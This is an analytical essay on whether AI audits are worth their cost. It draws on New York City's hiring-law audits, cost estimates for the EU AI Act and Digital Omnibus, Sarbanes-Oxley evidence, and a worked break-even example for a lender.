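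*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls the result "null compliance", a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

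The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help someone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

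Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and their findings were less favorable. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though each audit contains many ratios, which makes a low one more likely. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants had belonged to whichever group would lower the ratio most, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%. Some audits used invented data, including scores from a random number generator, from which nothing can be learned about how the tool treats real people. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law.

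In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department had caught about 6% of them. At that rate, its approval was very weak evidence that an audit had no problems. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

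### Explaining the difference

Raji and Buolamwini measured whether products improved, while the New York studies mostly measured whether employers published reports. So some hiring tools may have become fairer without outsiders being able to tell. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but that does not necessarily make its hiring fairer.

Even so, who controls the results probably explains much of the difference. The face-analysis researchers chose the products and published the error rates without needing anyone's consent. In New York, employers decide whether the law covers them, hire the auditor and post the summary, and those with bad results have the most reason not to publish them. The interviews with auditors support this explanation directly.

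Microsoft and IBM were also better able to make repairs, because they owned their models and better training data could make the products more accurate for everyone. Most New York employers rent their tools from a supplier, and often neither they nor their auditors can examine the model. A wrong guess about someone's gender is clearly an error, but an employer can dispute that a gap in selection rates needs fixing, because it may reflect different qualifications or unequal treatment earlier in people's lives rather than a biased tool.

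Competition may also have helped, since customers could compare named face-analysis products and switch. But publicity is not always enough. X's auditor published negative findings under the company's name, and X rejected the recommendations and changed auditors. Weak enforcement partly explains what happened in New York, but it cannot fully explain why the face-analysis companies responded differently, because nobody was enforcing anything against them either.

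There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed. New York could learn more by adopting Gerchick and colleagues' proposal that employers submit every audit to the responsible agency for publication in one place. If the city also required version numbers and tested the tools again after a year, it could see whether tools with low ratios improved once their owners could no longer hide the results. If those tools did not improve, the city would have a stronger case for setting a threshold and requiring repairs.

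## The argument that audits cost more than they are worth

Everything an audit needs, from an intact log to an independent checker and a re-test after repairs, costs money. Critics argue that the resulting assurance is not worth the price. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Audits, and the preparation for them, are expensive. Companies pay directly in fees and staff time, and indirectly when they delay or abandon products. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, made this case in 2021 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still sees overregulation of high-risk AI.
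2. The costs weigh most on small firms, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Mueller holds this too, as do many American critics of company audits.
3. Audits miss many of the faults they are meant to find. Cunningham (2025), of the University of Delaware, told a committee of the US Congress that audits of companies' internal controls had displaced the real goal, which is accurate accounts.
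4. A pass creates trust that the audit has not earned. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that many audits are rituals that produce comfort.
5. Liability, insurance or incident reporting would do the same job for less. This premise draws on the economics of law, where Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) set out when the threat of a lawsuit works better than rules.

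An expensive audit can still be worth buying if it prevents enough harm, so the first two premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. The argument also requires a premise that audits detect problems poorly or that a cheaper substitute exists.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the costs of the AI Act for the European Commission. They assumed that an average AI product cost €170,000 to develop and calculated the cost of each duty from the time it would take.

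| Duty | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. An outside examination of the product would add €16,800 to €23,000. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Renda and colleagues expected costs in 2025 to be about 36% lower than their basic estimates, because companies would do some of the work even without a law and get faster with practice. If 10% of AI products were high-risk, the worldwide cost for 2025 would be €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion.

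Mueller started from the same study and reached a much higher figure for Europe alone, €10.9 billion a year by 2025, or €31 billion over five years. He also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. A small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored the work that companies do anyway. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller answered that his figure included quality management systems. Commission staff had left these out, saying that most companies that make AI already have them. Mueller and his critics agreed that the cost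 depends heavily on the share of systems that count as high-risk.

CEPS's two corrections remove most of the gap between Mueller's estimate and the Commission's. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, Mueller's €10.9 billion a year falls to about €1.1 billion, and the second correction, a 36% reduction, leaves about €700 million. With the Commission's range of 5% to 15% for the high-risk share, the result is between €350 million and €1 billion. The Commission forecast at most €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

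The figure for small firms is harder to dismiss. An EU official told Tech Monitor that it was false, but €330,000 for a new quality management system and €71,400 for a year's maintenance add up to about €400,000. A small firm with one product and no such system could face that bill in its first year. CEPS accepts that these costs matter for small firms, but says only companies starting from nothing would pay them in full. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Haataja and Bryson, in a separate analysis of the costs, call the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist", and CEPS was defending its own study.

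All of these figures are forecasts, and most concern compliance in general, not audits. The Act allows the lender to assess its own credit model, so it would pay for the records and tests but not necessarily for an outside auditor. Renda and colleagues left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, and warned that a severe shortage of qualified assessors could make early assessments much more expensive. A sum of compliance costs also does not count benefits. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that such sums omit effects on consumers' trust, as well as the extra burden on small firms and the costs that companies pass on to customers.

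### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

Four years later, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) stated that there were still "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of its rules did not yet apply. It nevertheless estimated what companies and authorities would save from the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the high-risk rules.

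| Proposed change | Claimed saving per year | How the Commission reached it |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| Supervise more systems centrally | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |
| Lighten paperwork for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
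| End registration of systems exempted from the high-risk class | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 |
| Total | €297–433 million | |

At least half of the total comes from the first row, which has nothing to do with audits and depends on a guess that the training duty costs an average company up to €1,000. The second row is more relevant to the lender, whose own accuracy criteria are harder to defend without a standard. The 34% comes from 44 responses to a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if one takes the middle of each range, uses 80% for the top group and assumes that those who gave no figure expected no increase. Excluding them raises the average to about 57% and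 the saving to between €113 million and €340 million, so the treatment of a few responses can change the estimate by more than €100 million.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the European Commission counted only savings. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already spent money doing so, and may have to spend more to adapt to the new rules. Ending registration saves each company €100 but makes it harder for authorities to find systems that their makers have wrongly exempted. The same objection applies to the wider digital package, which the Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims will save up to €5 billion by 2029.

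The changes did not settle the argument over cost. Raposo calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly allowed more time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

### What it costs to run the tests

The human work in a test, such as reading documents, interviewing staff and judging results, usually costs far more than the computing. *API-TAIL*, the check on which model a chatbot supplier is using, cost less than 16 cents in fees per audit.

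Rerunning the lender's credit model on 100,000 applications would cost almost nothing, but it would cost more to find out whether the refused applicants would have repaid. In the experiment with 500 loans, 350 borrowers repay and earn the lender €100 each, while 150 default and lose it €500 each. The lender therefore loses €40,000 to get information that its existing records do not contain. It need not repeat the experiment every year if its applicants and its model change slowly.

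Paying people to mark a chatbot's answers can cost as much. To show that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, an auditor needs 30,000 answers without a failure. If a person takes two minutes to mark each answer, that is 1,000 hours of work, or €40,000 at the €40 an hour that the Commission uses for its labour costs. An automated grader could mark all 30,000, with people checking 1,000 of them for about €1,300. But when failures are this rare, a random 1,000 answers would probably contain none, so the check would reveal little about how many failures the grader misses. The auditor could measure this by planting bad answers among the good ones, but that would add back some of the cost.

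### Two decades of audits under Section 404

AI audits are too new for anyone to have measured their long-run costs and benefits. The closest comparison is with the audits required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Many small or newly listed companies are exempt from 404(b) but not from 404(a), so researchers can study what the outside check adds.

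GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid for early checks, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. The sample does not represent all listed companies, and some pay far more. The chief executive of Arcutis, a drug company founded in 2016, told Congress that the company had spent $11 million on 404(b) so far, according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*.

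According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supporters of the rule expected costs to fall with experience. In one survey, however, companies' internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's demands, but the regulator replied that its standard had not changed since 2007.

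There is strong evidence that small firms bear a heavier burden. In the same survey, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million a year internally, while those with more than $10 billion spent only about $1.8 million. *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that small firms paid proportionately more for the audit even after the regulator revised its standard to help them. The paper adds that this does not prove that the costs exceed the benefits. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) reviewed earlier studies and found qualified support for the view that the law hurt small firms, at least at first.

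Indirect costs are harder to measure and may be larger. Allen (2025) told Congress that 404(b) may lead young firms of any size to invest less in innovation and produce less of it. GAO also cites research that found companies that kept their exemption from 404(b) invested more in research and development. An AI developer might similarly drop a product that could not earn back the cost of its first audit, and figures for audit spending would not include that loss.

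Detection was weak too. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had given the other 66% a favourable opinion, which they revised only after the problem was public. A separate study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported serious weaknesses beforehand in 36, or 28%. These figures only approximate detection rates, because a company can have good controls and still publish wrong accounts. Cunningham makes the same point against the law itself, writing that "compliance is not the same as accuracy".

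Yet an audit that detected only a modest share of problems may still have been worth its cost. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of those companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective and did not fix the weaknesses, which lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the bad news, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

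The $719 million in lost performance is the better figure to compare with the savings. A delayed fall in price mainly shifts losses from investors who sell before the fall to those who buy from them, so it would be wrong to add that figure to the $719 million. The savings leave out the time that staff would have spent with auditors. If that time had cost as much as the fees, the exemption would have saved $776 million, slightly more than the lost performance. That probably overstates the savings, since companies must document and test their controls under 404(a) anyway. The result favours the audits, but it would not take a large error in the estimates to reverse it.

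In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed exempting about 1,600 more companies from the outside check, 58% of those it now covers. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler rules but opposes the proposal, and calls the evidence that lower costs bring more companies to the stock market "mixed at best". Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that accounting firms also oppose the proposal, which puts more than $400 million of their fees at risk. That averages about $250,000 for each of the 1,600 companies, close to GAO's median.

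### Comfort and ritual

Power's objection would apply even if audits were free. He observed that auditors in Britain increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Such an audit produces a reassuring report whether or not the work is good, and when a scandal follows, people usually respond by demanding more audits. Section 404(b) audits fit this description because they check controls. So do the platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act in which auditors checked only whether a documented process existed.

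Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of the unearned trust. With the first section's prior of 80% and false alarm rate of 5%, a reader who believes that the auditor catches 90% of faulty systems will be about 97% confident that a system that passes is sound. If the auditor really catches 34%, the reader should be only about 85% confident. The reader will expect about three of every 100 lenders that pass to have faulty systems, when about fifteen do.

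It is less clear that readers are this trusting. Studies that GAO reviewed found signs that investors demand a higher return from newly listed companies that are exempt from some disclosures and audits, so investors seem to value the missing information. That doesn't show that they overvalue a passed audit. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit of controls would raise their confidence in a company's reporting, while a third said that it might not affect the company's rating. Professional readers can probably discount a weak audit, but a loan applicant who sees a seal on the lender's website is much less likely to be able to.

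### A break-even sum for the lender

Whether the lender should buy an audit depends on a few quantities that it can at least estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its system has a serious fault, which would cause €2 million of harm. If the auditor finds the fault, there is an 80% chance that the lender corrects it in time. The auditor wrongly flags 5% of sound systems, and each false alarm costs €100,000 in investigations and delayed loans. The audit costs €200,000. Its expected return, before paying for it, is

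return = *p* × *d* × *c* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *A*

where *p* is the chance of a fault, *d* the detection rate, *c* the share of detected faults that the lender corrects, *H* the harm, *f* the false alarm rate and *A* the cost of a false alarm.

| | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | €160,000 | €288,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Return | €156,000 | €284,000 |
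| Price of the audit | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Result | Loses €44,000 | Gains €84,000 |

The audit breaks even at a detection rate of about 64%. At the 34% rate from the Sarbanes-Oxley research, it would be worth about €105,000, roughly half its price. Critics are therefore right to question how much auditors find, but their conclusion follows only for audits at this price and for harm of this size. At a 50% detection rate, the audit would pay for itself if the harm were more than €2.55 million, or if the chance of a fault were above about 25%.

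The return on an audit depends as much on correcting faults as on finding them. If the lender corrected only half the faults the better auditor found, the return would drop from €284,000 to €176,000, and the audit would lose money.

### Deterrence, outsiders, shared tools and false confidence

The sum leaves out several effects, and some of them reverse the result.

If staff know that an auditor is coming, they may make fewer mistakes, much as factories in Gujarat cut their pollution once auditors reported it honestly. If the prospect of an audit reduces the chance of a fault from 20% to 15%, that alone avoids €100,000 of expected harm. The auditor then has fewer faults to find, but the total return at 50% detection still rises to about €216,000, enough to cover the audit's price. The extra care takes staff time, which would reduce the gain.

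Much of the harm may fall on people outside the lender. If applicants whom the model wrongly refuses bear half of the €2 million, even the better audit returns only €140,000 to the lender. A lender that considered only its own finances would not buy that audit, although it returns €284,000 in total. This is the main economic case for requiring audits by law, but it does not apply where the company bears all the harm itself.

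Later audits can be cheaper than the first. If €80,000 of the first audit's price goes on preparing the loan file and the testing software, each later audit would cost €120,000. The average price over three years would be about €147,000, and the audit with 50% detection would just pay for itself if the risk of a new fault stayed the same each year.

False confidence reduces the return on an audit. Suppose the bank that buys the lender's loans already runs its own checks, which would catch 30% of faults and so avoid €96,000 of expected harm. If the bank stops checking because the lender now has an auditor, the audit's return falls by that amount. The better audit would then add €188,000, which is less than it costs, though the bank would save whatever it spent on its own checks. The remedy is for the bank to keep checking whatever the auditor does not cover, which it can do only if the report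 states clearly what the auditor left out.

### Liability, insurance and incident reports

Liability is attractive because it costs little until something goes wrong, and because it lets the company, which knows its own system best, decide how to prevent harm. Shavell's analysis also shows that liability fails when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause or when victims are unlikely to sue.

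For the bank that buys loans, a contract might well be better than an audit. The lender could promise to buy back loans if defaults exceed the predicted rate by more than an agreed margin. The bank would see the defaults, know whom to hold responsible and have the means to sue. The refused applicants have none of these advantages. An applicant who would have repaid sees one refusal letter and cannot compare it with 39,999 others. A lawsuit would also need the logs and test results that an audit relies on, so liability would save the auditor's fee but not the cost of the records. And if a fault could cause harm far larger than the company's assets, the threat of damages is a much weaker deterrent, because a bankrupt company pays only part of them.

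Insurance deals with part of that problem, since the insurer can pay when the company cannot, but the insurer has to set a price. For the lender, a policy covering the full €2 million would have to cost at least €400,000 on average, because the chance of a fault is 20%. If the system passes an audit by the auditor with 90% detection, the chance of a remaining fault falls to about 2.6% and the expected loss to about €51,000. If it passes an audit by the auditor with 50% detection, the expected loss is still about €233,000. An insurer would therefore have good reason to demand an audit and to care which auditor did it. Brundage and colleagues treat insurance as a way to encourage audits, not to replace them. They report that insurers are seeking to exclude AI risks from their policies. They want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require the frontier developers that governments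 buy from to carry explicit cover.

Incident reports are the cheapest of the three, and they reveal faults that occurred in real use rather than in an auditor's tests. They work best for harm that somebody notices, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. They work badly when nobody notices, as when a lending model rejects applicants who would have repaid. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and uncovered almost nothing. Incident reports also arrive after the harm. That may be acceptable for a lender, which can compensate people and change the model. It is a poor plan for the rare but catastrophic failures that concern regulators of frontier AI, because the first report could describe the accident that the rules were supposed to prevent.

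These tools could therefore replace audits when the harm is visible, the victims can sue, and the responsible party can afford to compensate them. When the harm is hidden or very large, the tools either fail or depend on much the same evidence as audits do.

### Cheaper audits

Defenders of audits can accept much of the complaint about cost and still reduce the cost, for example by matching the effort to the risk. Brundage and colleagues would vary the depth of an audit with its purpose, and the AI Act places its heaviest duties on an estimated 5% to 15% of systems. This approach addresses the complaints about total cost and about small firms. A lender a tenth of the size, with a tenth of the potential harm, should not pay €200,000 for an audit that could avoid only €28,800 of harm even at 90% detection. It might instead pay a few thousand euros for someone to recalculate its default rates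 from the loan file.

But a company's size or age is a poor measure of risk. From 2014 to 2016, about 4% of the young companies exempt from 404(b) had to make serious corrections to their accounts each year, compared with 1.5% of the largest companies. Georgiev points out that the SEC's proposal would also exempt GE Vernova, whose publicly held shares are worth $144 billion, because it has been listed separately for less than five years. For AI, the better measures are how many people a system affects and how badly it could hurt them.

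Companies can also use the same evidence for several purposes. A lender could use one file of predictions and repayments for its duties under the AI Act, discrimination law and financial supervision, although each still needs its own criterion. Companies told the Commission that overlapping laws were a burden and asked that authorities recognise one another's checks. Renda and colleagues note that products can share a quality management system, so a company with ten products would pay about €26,000 to €40,000 per product in the first year, compared with €264,000 to €401,000 for a company with one. Sharing evidence and systems lowers total costs, but it helps large companies more than small ones. Small lenders would gain if the supplier of a shared model paid for one audit of it and each lender tested only its own settings and applicants.

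Automation is a third way to save. Software can record events, recalculate figures and repeat tests, and Beshane's prototype could durably log a year of the lender's applications in about seven minutes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. Industry representatives told GAO that auditors have to test new software before they can rely on it, so the savings may take time. Automation can also improve detection, since a program can check all 60,000 loans where a person would check a sample, but it finds only the kinds of problems someone has programmed it to detect.

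These savings don't address unearned trust. To avoid it, readers need to know how often the auditor finds faults, which requires testing auditors on systems with known faults. The lender has its own reason to ask for that figure before signing a contract, since an auditor with a 90% detection rate is worth €128,000 more to the lender and its applicants than one with a 50% rate.
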